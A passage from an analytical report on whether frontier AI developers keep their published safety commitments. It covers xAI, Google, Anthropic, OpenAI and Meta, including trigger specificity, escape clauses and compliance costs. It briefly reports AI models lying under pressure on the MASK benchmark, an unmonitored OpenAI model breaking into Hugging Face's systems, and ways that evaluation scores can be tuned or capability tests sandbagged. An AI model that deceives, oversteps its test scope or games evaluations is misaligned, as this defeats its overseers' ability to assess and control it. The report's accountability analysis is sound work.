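This doesn't show that a good record makes a developer less reliable. The percentages account for how many commitments each developer had made but not for how demanding they were, and a strict commitment has more room to be weakened than a vague one. Zhu's method gives a small change of scope the same weight as an abandoned pause, and it counts a change as a weakening even if it also strengthens the commitment in another way. An AI model did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, and no second person coded the commitments independently. With only five developers, a couple of different coding judgements could change the order.

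Still, the two tests together suggest that the White House scores measure how much safety work a company does and how much of it the company publishes. Both persisted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the only companies in both the White House study and the 2026 index, scored between 67% and 83% in the study and took the top four places in the index. But all four weakened their pause pledges, so no score from 2024 could have distinguished companies that would keep a burdensome promise from those that would not.

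### Google, xAI and Anthropic

A developer's history can show whether it repeats the same kind of lapse. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report on every significant new model, and Fortune (2025) judged that this promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific safety tests, according to TIME, and it published a longer technical report in late June.

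In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They also objected that Google had not confirmed whether government bodies had tested the model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers. But the external testing also came late. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the testers focused on a preview labelled 05-06, apparently for 6 May, and did not test the final version.

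"Kept late" seems the fairest score. The White House text sets no deadline for the reports, so Google can argue that it complied. But most people would expect a safety report by the time they can use the model, because a later one can't help them decide whether to use it.

Google did something similar in February 2026 with Deep Think, for which it pointed to an older model's safety evaluations. The Gemini 2.5 Pro episode would have been a better guide to that release than Google's White House score for public reporting, which was a high 86%. However, Google's rivals were behaving similarly. Nolan notes that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model. Google's repeated lapse may therefore reflect industry-wide habits.

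xAI and Meta started from a similar position, since the Midas Project found both of them short of the Seoul commitment in February 2025. xAI continued as it had begun. It released a model that exceeded its own limit on dishonesty a week after publishing the limit. Zhu found that xAI revised its framework four times by June 2026 without publishing any account of the changes, and it did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey after answering the previous one.

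Meta improved, rising from sixth to fourth in the index. Its 2026 framework added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11. However, Meta also weakened its pause pledge. A grader who had marked Meta and xAI down equally in early 2025 would have been right about xAI but too harsh on Meta.

Anthropic's early lapses were much smaller. On Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page, the company reported in October 2024 that it had reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortcomings:

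- It had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval that the policy allowed.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests of how well a model works on its own, without making the change to the policy that one reading of the text required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it try a question several times. A model tested in this way can look less capable than it is.
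- In one area, the evaluations were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy described. The margin was meant to ensure that Anthropic would notice a dangerous capability before a model trained with six times as much computing power had it.

Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than a minimal safety risk. That is plausible for a three-day delay, but the judgment about the weak evaluations is harder for an outsider to check. Few companies volunteer such a list, so a grader should give Anthropic some credit for it.

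How Anthropic resolved the lapses may have been more informative than the lapses themselves. In one case it changed its conduct, by starting to track the missing techniques. In the other three it changed the policy's text. The new version extended the interval from three months to six, removed the ambiguity about the tests, and noted that current methods could not give confident predictions about the margin. Each change had a reasonable explanation, and one lesson the company drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and in February 2026 it dropped the pause commitment. A grader in 2024 could have predicted that Anthropic would openly rewrite awkward rules. That pattern is easier to see in hindsight, though, and it would not have shown how far the later revisions would go.

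Anthropic also kept promises during this period. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two weeks before it dropped the pause commitment. Writing the report took staff time but, unlike a pause, didn't require Anthropic to stop work on a model. The same priorities could therefore have led the company to keep one promise and drop the other.

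### Biases in the record

Counting broken promises makes developers that promise more look worse. Suppose one developer makes 40 promises and keeps 90% of them, while another makes five and keeps 60%. The first is more reliable but has broken four promises, while the second has broken only two. Comparing the share of promises kept corrects for this, but not for the fact that an ambitious developer's promises are harder to keep. Anthropic could abandon a pause commitment only because it had made one, whereas Alibaba and DeepSeek can't have missed the deadline in the Seoul commitments because they never signed them.

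Journalists and campaigners also pay most attention to the largest developers and to those with a good reputation to lose. The British lawmakers wrote about Google, whose AI laboratory has its headquarters in London, but not about Meta, which had published an equally thin model card. If outsiders notice half of one company's breaches and a tenth of another's, the first will appear to have committed five times as many even if the true numbers are the same. Checking every signatory of the same commitment, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids much of this bias.

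Developers' own announcements make their records look better than they are. For eight revisions that came with some explanation, Zhu checked whether the explanation disclosed each significant change to a commitment. For 64% of the changes, the explanation either left out the change or mentioned only the general type of commitment involved. This was true of 70% of weakened commitments but only 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu doesn't infer that developers meant to hide anything, since the people who write the explanations may be keener to describe what they have added. But a grader who relies on these explanations will miss more weakened commitments than strengthened ones, so graders need to compare the old and new texts directly.

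Finally, past conduct may be a poor guide if a developer's leaders or their aims have since changed, or if the stakes have risen under the same leaders. Most of the White House commitments covered activities that companies could carry out alongside a launch. By 2026, developers had models they considered too dangerous to release without strict limits, and keeping a promise could mean forgoing much of a launch's revenue. No developer's record from 2023 or 2024 includes a decision like that.

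A grader can allow for some of these problems by counting only promises similar to the new one and by not reading too much into a few cases. One standard method adds some imaginary past promises, kept at the base rate. If a developer has kept k of n similar promises, the base rate is b, and the grader adds four imaginary cases, the forecast is

(k + 4b) / (n + 4).

If the base rate is 50% and counts as much as four past cases, a developer that has kept three out of three similar promises gets a forecast of 5/7, or 71%, instead of 100%. A developer that has kept thirty promises to publish reports but broken its only promise to delay a model gets 94% for its next promise to publish and 40% for its next promise to delay. Combining the two types would give 91% for both, which is far too high for the delay. The weight of four cases is a judgement, and with a larger weight the forecast would move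 away from the base rate more slowly.

### Whether lists of broken promises discourage promises

Some people who follow AI developers' commitments worry that publicising broken ones will backfire. A company can appear on a list of broken promises only if it has promised something definite enough to break, so its safest response is to promise less or use vaguer words. The list may also mislead readers, because a company that makes ten serious commitments and breaks two is probably more careful than one that makes none.

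The worry is reasonable, but it applies mainly to lists that record only failures. A table could instead show, for each safeguard, whether each company has never promised it, has promised it but not delivered, or has put it in place. A company that promised nothing would then have the worst record. The Future of Life Institute's index works roughly like this. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, and Mistral, which signed them but published no framework, both got an F for safety frameworks, so neither gained by staying silent. However, such a grade mixes how much a company has promised with how much it has done, so a grader who wants to forecast adherence still has to separately record the share of promises kept.

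Failing to record broken promises would also do harm. Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project argues that companies should not profit from the reputation a safety promise brings if they then break the promise. If nobody kept track, a promise would no longer be a costly signal. California and New York law requires the largest developers to publish a framework, so if tracking discourages them, it is more likely to make their wording vaguer than to stop them from publishing.

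## Specificity of triggers

A developer can avoid being listed as having broken its promises by wording them so that nobody can tell when it has to act. Outsiders can check for this in advance because the wording is public, so specificity is one of the easiest indicators to measure. It is harder to find out whether developers keep specific promises more often or only get caught more often when they break them.

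### What makes a trigger specific

A fully specific trigger names a test, a numerical threshold, a deadline, the action the developer must take, and the person who decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

A vague commitment lets the developer fill in these parts later. For example, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) states that if the company learned of an imminent disaster, it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if it determines that leaving the system running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. The table compares this with an invented, specific version.

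| Part | xAI's wording | Invented specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Test | None | 200 requests for help attacking a power grid, put to the public model every week |
| Number | A "material" and "unjustifiable" increase in likelihood | Usable help with more than 10 of the 200 |
| Deadline | None | 24 hours after the result |
| Action | "may" shut down the system | Close public access until the model passes a repeat test |
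| Decider | "we" | The head of safety, whom the chief executive can overrule only in a published statement |

xAI could follow its own wording and still leave the system on through almost anything. Under the invented version, anyone who knew the test result and the time could say whether the company had complied. But the invented version covers only power grids, and it would do nothing about a model that helped someone spread a disease. A developer can limit this problem by keeping the general promise and adding specific ones for dangers it already knows how to test.

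It is easy to overlook who decides what an ambiguous policy means. Under a footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company resolves unintentional ambiguities by following the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. This avoids deadlock, but a chief executive with a model to release has an interest in how the policy is interpreted.

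### How specific the frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises decisions about them. Each score runs from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will".

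Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A developer that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54%, so developers could close much of the gap by adopting what rivals have already written down.

Several of the weakest areas concern specificity. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most developers also used phrases like "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Such wording made it hard for the researchers to tell whether developers had kept their commitments.

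The scores are an imperfect measure of specificity because they also depend on breadth and good governance, and a framework can earn marks for a precise threshold that is far too high to prevent harm. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%, a role disclosed in the study. The scores are based only on what developers wrote, so they cannot show whether the developers with the clearest promises kept them.

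### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI provided an early test of a precise trigger. MASK, the benchmark it chose, first records what a model says under pressure to lie, then questions it neutrally to establish what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief but contradicted it under pressure. In its August 2025 framework, xAI made deployment conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

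xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reports a rate of 71.9%. xAI's defence was that it had built the model for coding and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". Earlier in the same document, however, xAI explained that it had run most of its usual safety tests precisely because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models do.

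The limit also had no exception for coding models. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the limit applied to every deployment, regardless of a model's abilities or purpose. xAI never mentioned the limit in the model card, let alone argued that it did not apply. Scoring the commitment as "broken" is therefore at least as fair as scoring it as "reinterpreted".

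A precise trigger makes a breach easy to prove, but someone still has to check for one. Anyone could have found xAI's breach of its safety policy by comparing two numbers in two public documents, yet it took about a month to reach the press. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* credits AI Lab Watch with spotting it.

A precise trigger also doesn't help outsiders if the developer can withhold the score. The second limit in xAI's framework required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. The model card for Grok Code Fast 1 shows that the model refused a broader set of harmful requests almost every time, but the card gives no result for that benchmark, so the outcome for the second limit is "undisclosed".

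Some of xAI's other numbers never became commitments. xAI's *RMF Draft* (February 2025) gave the threshold for a test of practical virology skills as "X% (e.g. 15%)", and xAI said it would choose real thresholds later. The August framework had no threshold for that test. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 28.7% on the test's text-only questions, nearly twice the example figure. A grader who counted the draft's placeholder as a specific trigger would have been too generous.

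### Disputed wording at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, "high" for cybersecurity. The dispute was about what the company then had to do, not whether the model had reached the threshold. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the standard in its framework.

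OpenAI called the framework "ambiguous" and said the misalignment safeguards were only for models that could also act alone over long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to test for. One more sentence in the framework could have removed the ambiguity, either by making the cybersecurity rating sufficient to trigger the safeguards or by naming a substitute test for autonomy.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think mode, released on 12 February 2026, scored more than twice as high on a reasoning benchmark as Gemini 3 Pro, the model that Google had evaluated. Most people would call that increase material. But the framework does not define "material", so Google could reply that Deep Think uses more computation on each answer and that a benchmark of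 abstract puzzles does not measure danger.

Google's defence was that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, a spokesperson said that further tests had also shown Deep Think to be safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after Deep Think with a separate model card, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, but its second could still be true. In that case, the company may have kept its promise to evaluate the model but shown no one the results.

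Neither case can be clearly scored as a commitment kept or broken. If "material" had been defined numerically, such as a rise of ten points on any of three listed benchmarks, outsiders could have quickly settled part of the Google dispute.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic has met at least one specific goal ahead of time. When it replaced its policy in February 2026, it began publishing a list of dated safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal in the May 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* was to build, by 1 January 2027, a method of attacking its own safeguards that "outperforms the collective contributions" of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks.

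Anthropic announced on 19 October 2026 that it had reached the goal. It had compared an automated system with the outsiders who attacked its biological weapons filters in bounties between April and September. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of filter, making 24 pairs. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other, and it took one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months.

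This is good evidence that Anthropic did the work, but it is less conclusive than it looks from the numbers. The goal specified what to beat but not how to measure success, and Anthropic both chose the measure and judged the result. Beating the best submission on each question is also not quite the same as beating everyone's contributions together. The goal was also in the company's interest, because a faster way to find holes in its filters saves money on bounties.

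The other goals on the May list give some context.

| Goal | Target | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks that outperform the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Completed, according to an update of 8 July |
| Experimental security projects | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
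| Checks that training follows Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Central monitoring of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Better security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due |

Anthropic reported fully meeting two of the four goals it had closed, and it gave reasons for the delay and the retirement. For example, it said a routine check of its training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Anthropic was free to make these changes, but they were noticeable only because the goals had dates.

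### Escape clauses

A developer can write a precise trigger and then greatly weaken it with an escape clause. The usual justification is that if a careless rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a developer that holds back may lose a great deal and protect nobody. This argument is reasonable, but it applies most often when the promise is hardest to keep.

Anthropic's clause became broader with each major version. The first version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), let the company consider loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would have to consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. A footnote ruled out ordinary competition as an excuse, because the fact that other companies' models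 posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

The second version, from October 2024, no longer required an emergency or a bad actor. The clause applied if any other developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in response, since its own model would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic put this clause in a footnote and left it out of its list of the most notable changes. Many people still regarded the policy as binding, and GovAI notes that the company did not correct them.

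The third version, which also removed the pause commitment, reversed the condition. The July update to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay its most capable models in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make that argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

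The third version changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the second, it remained bound unless it could point to a careless rival. Now it can proceed unless it has good evidence about every relevant rival. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack this information, so the commitments to delay may rarely apply. It kept some promises that do not depend on competitors, such as maintaining its current protections against chemical and biological misuse.

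OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say their safeguards may depend on what other developers do. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind presents its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry, and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. OpenAI's version is easier to check, because outsiders can see whether it has publicly acknowledged an adjustment.

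Clauses like these can also trigger one another. Suppose three developers each promise a safeguard unless a rival drops it. If one drops it, the other two can do the same without breaking their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns of this kind of collective weakening. A grader should therefore treat such promises as linked rather than as independent chances of compliance.

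### The right to revise

A developer that can rewrite a trigger doesn't need an escape clause to avoid it. In August 2025, xAI reserved the right to revise its list of benchmarks. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with Californian law, also reserves a general right to change its approach, as does its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

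Anthropic's policy began with precise triggers and moved away from them. The 2023 version required stronger safeguards for a model that succeeded at 50% of a listed set of tasks, which were designed to show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint that only prompted further evaluation, because it no longer thought those abilities needed the stronger safeguards. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

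These problems are real, but an argument is much harder for outsiders to assess than a number, particularly when the developer also judges it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the current version of Anthropic's policy on these grounds: "They decide what is a good argument."

A numerical trigger can still require judgement. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which in 2024 it defined partly as two years of average progress in one year. It measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Average growth was about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. The July 2026 version uses the same logic, giving the example that if normal progress is 9-fold a year, the trigger is 81-fold. However, Anthropic must also judge whether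 automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

Anthropic reworded this threshold four times between March 2025 and July 2026. It explained on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page that readers of one version could not tell whether the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. These differ greatly because twice the research effort may produce much less than twice the progress. By July 2026, Anthropic conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Such frequent rewording probably reflects honest difficulty, but it also means a forecast about the trigger can go out of date within months.

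### Tuning to a number

Once a developer has committed to a numerical threshold, it can change the model, the test or how it runs the test until the result meets the threshold. After Grok Code Fast 1, the dishonesty rates of xAI's models moved to just below the company's limit of 50%. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, gives that model a rate of 47%, but 63% when it answers without reasoning first. Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. The limit may have led xAI to make its models more honest, as such a limit should, but the Grok 4 Fast scores show how much the result can depend on the setting a developer chooses to report.

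xAI later changed the test. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) it used a modified version of MASK. Both xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which the company published under its newer name, list a test called "MASK-Rectified". The new version may well be better, since benchmarks often contain faulty questions. But a limit of 50% on one test does not carry over to another. If the new questions are easier to answer honestly, the same limit allows a less honest model.

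Training can have a similar effect. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI describes penalising deception in settings designed to provoke it. This is a sensible way to make a model more honest, but if those settings closely resemble the test, the score may improve more than the model's honesty elsewhere.

A developer can pass a test without changing anything important by repeating it. Suppose a model is dishonest 51% of the time, the limit is 50%, and each test uses 1,000 fresh questions. The model will score below 50% by luck about 25% of the time. If the developer tests five nearly identical versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. A better trigger would fix the test settings and the number of attempts in advance, keep some questions secret, and require a score clearly below the limit.

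Tests of dangerous abilities create the opposite temptation, because a low score suits the developer. A developer can get one by making little effort to draw out the model's best performance. Karnofsky, in a passage Gallagher quotes, says Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. But any developer whose trigger has burdensome consequences would face this pressure, and it is strongest where the trigger leaves room for judgement.

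### Whether specificity predicts compliance

Comparing the compliance records of specific and vague promises is misleading because outsiders detect a larger share of the breaches of specific ones. Suppose developers make ten promises of each type and keep seven of each. If outsiders detect all three breaches of the specific promises but only one breach of the vague ones, compliance will appear to be 70% for specific promises and 90% for vague ones, even though the true rate is 70% for both.

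The cases so far give little sign that specificity makes developers comply. xAI ignored a precise limit within a week. Anthropic beat a dated target, but meeting it served the company's own interests. OpenAI and Google might have behaved the same way under clearer rules, though their conduct would have been harder to defend. xAI's later scores, just under 50%, are the best evidence that a numerical limit can influence a developer, but tuning would also produce such scores.

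Three of the developers that SaferAI scored later made major revisions, in 2026. Anthropic, which had the highest score (34%), weakened, removed or moved 81% of its commitments by Zhu's count. Meta (21%) and Microsoft (18%) did the same to 22% and 23% of theirs. Three developers are far too few to establish a pattern, and the scores measure more than specificity. But the result is what one would expect if detailed promises become inconvenient sooner and developers can withdraw them with few consequences.

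For each promise, a grader should separately forecast how likely the developer is to keep it and how likely outsiders are to be able to tell whether it was kept. A specific trigger should greatly raise the chance that outsiders can tell, but only slightly raise the chance that the developer keeps the promise. It may not raise the latter chance at all if the developer can use an escape clause or rewrite the trigger without much embarrassment.

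## Cost of compliance relative to revenue

This indicator compares the cost of keeping a promise with the developer's revenue. A grader would want to estimate that cost in advance because a developer that can easily rewrite a promise has little reason to keep it once keeping it becomes expensive.

### Estimating the cost

Keeping a safety promise can cost a developer in four ways. *Direct spending* pays for staff, outside testers and security equipment. *Computing overhead* is the extra processing that a safeguard uses, for example when a second program checks everything a model writes. *Delayed revenue* is the income a developer forgoes when it delays a model's release until the safeguards are ready. *Lost position* is the harm from rivals pulling ahead during that delay and taking customers, staff or investors.

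Outsiders can estimate parts of the cost of compliance. Developers sometimes announce how many people they have moved to safety work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Developers also occasionally disclose a safeguard's overhead as a percentage, but they rarely disclose the amount of computing it applies to. The length of a delay is often public, but only the developer knows how much the delayed model would probably have earned. Lost market position is the hardest cost to estimate because nobody can observe how many customers would otherwise have signed up.

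The table compares some possible costs with OpenAI's revenue. At the end of November 2026, that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is $137 million a day, or $95,000 a minute. The 20% overhead is OpenAI's estimate for its newest monitoring, and the other inputs in the first four rows are assumptions.

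| Cost | Assumption | Amount | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | 150 engineers at $1 million each a year | $150m | 0.3% |
| Computing overhead | 20% on top of $5 billion of monitored computing a year | $1bn | 2% |
| A month's delay | The new model would have raised revenue by 10% | $417m | 0.8% |
| Lost position | Rivals take 2% of revenue for a year | $1bn | 2% |
| A fine | $1 million | $1m | 0.002% |

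Delaying a new model by a month costs the developer much less than a month's revenue (about $4.2 billion), because customers keep paying for the older models. The developer loses only the revenue the new model would have added. If the delay also drives customers to a rival, the permanent loss of their business can easily exceed the revenue lost during the delay.

California's SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which is about ten and a half minutes of OpenAI's revenue. On the table's assumptions, delaying a model by two hours would cost more than that. A developer that cared only about the fine would therefore pay it rather than delay a model by a day.

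Revenue growth reduces the engineers' cost and the fine as shares of revenue, but not the cost of a delay. If OpenAI's revenue doubled, the same 150 engineers would cost half as large a share of it, and the fine would fall to five minutes of revenue. A month's delay to a model that adds 10% to revenue would still cost 0.8%, or $833 million.

Companies also count revenue differently. News outlets reported a figure of $70 billion for OpenAI in September, but sources later told Axios that it included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. A grader who compares the two companies without correcting for this difference will make Anthropic's commitments look less expensive relative to revenue. A company with high revenue can also be losing money. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating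 loss of $10.9 billion. A company in that position has to raise the money for any new safeguard from investors, so a cost of 2% of revenue may be harder to bear than it would be for a profitable company.

### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's older policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was mainly for models that might help people with fairly modest resources and expertise to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025. Its policy required them because the company could no longer make a good enough case that its new model's risk was low, even though it had not established that the model was dangerous.

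Anthropic's compliance work placed demands on its staff and products that revenue figures do not capture. The company built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and had to run them inside its ordinary products. Karnofsky describes how staff had to keep updating those products as the classifiers changed, deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who should be exempt, and get partner companies to run the same checks. For security, Anthropic concentrated on limiting how much data could leave its systems, which makes stealing a model's weights slower.

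Anthropic says in its own review that it did this "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but it gives no figure. The deployment commitment still counts as kept, because the company did the work, reported it and maintained the safeguards.

It is less clear whether Anthropic kept the security promise. About a week before the activation, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered them, and Karnofsky considered only the easier reading reasonably achievable. The amendment appears to have settled the disagreement in favour of that reading. A grader should record the deployment promise as kept and the part about insiders as removed by amendment. This split also fits the indicator, since Anthropic carried out the parts it could afford and removed the part it did not consider reasonably achievable.

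### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's policy defined safety levels in detail up to ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and ASL-5 mostly blank. People generally took those two levels to mean protection against state-backed attackers. If Anthropic's models became dangerous enough to need that protection and the company could not provide it, the policy required a pause.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the pause commitment. It argued mainly that the danger depends on every developer, so if one careful company stopped while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

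Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, it had expected crossing a threshold to be a clear event that could persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was murky. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it was hard to argue that the risk was low, but passing them was poor evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it finished. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to put the highest-level safeguards in place alone. Anthropic quoted a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

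Anthropic says it could have solved its problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Easy definitions would also have been much harder for outsiders to notice than the change Anthropic made, so the company deserves some credit for making that change openly.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, as Karnofsky complained and GovAI notes. An expensive promise can therefore fail without a visible breach if the people who assess whether it applies lean towards the answer that costs less.

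More broadly, Karnofsky thinks a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible for the commercial harm it does. He does not value the company's profits for their own sake, but he worries that burdensome measures with modest benefits cause a backlash and discredit safety work in general. He also thought that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He had never regarded a voluntary pause as a central aim of safety policies, and he did not believe that such a policy would lead any leading developer to slow down significantly by itself.

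This argument is coherent, but if the people in charge of a policy did not expect any company to carry out its most expensive promise, outsiders who relied on the text, including graders, had the wrong forecast from the start.

Critics called the change a broken promise. Some said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that people had chosen careers partly on that basis. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", though he thought ending the experiment was better than pretending it worked.

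Mowshowitz's description slightly overstates the change, because Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do and to publish regular reports on its models' risks. But the critics' complaint about the pause is fair. The text allowed revisions and contained an escape clause, so Anthropic did not break its rules by changing them, yet it let many people believe the commitment was firmer than that. The right score is "revised away", since Anthropic itself says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels.

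In GovAI's assessment, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund started out rather negative and became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the commitment and use the escape clause, or drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its model added little risk, even if it added a lot. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they feared that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

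They also pointed out that Anthropic could have replaced the expensive promise with cheaper ones that were still binding, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. The cost of such a promise is known, so outsiders could compare it with revenue before deciding how far to trust the promise.

The pause commitment had not been reinstated by December 2026. The July update still requires a delay in two situations, both of which limit the cost of delaying. A company with a clear lead can wait without falling behind, and a company whose rivals are all more careful has less reason to fear that they will race ahead.

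### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice six months later, when it had reached or was about to reach a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, its coming model. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest.

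Shortly before, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time, which its chief scientist attributed to underestimating what the model could do.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. The monitoring checks a model's internal activity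 at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful systems. Staff should stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

OpenAI estimates the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, and says that this varies considerably between workloads. This is one of the few such figures a developer has given for a safeguard. It is not a share of OpenAI's total computing, because some of the company's work is not monitored. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from rebuilding its research systems, but gave no amount.

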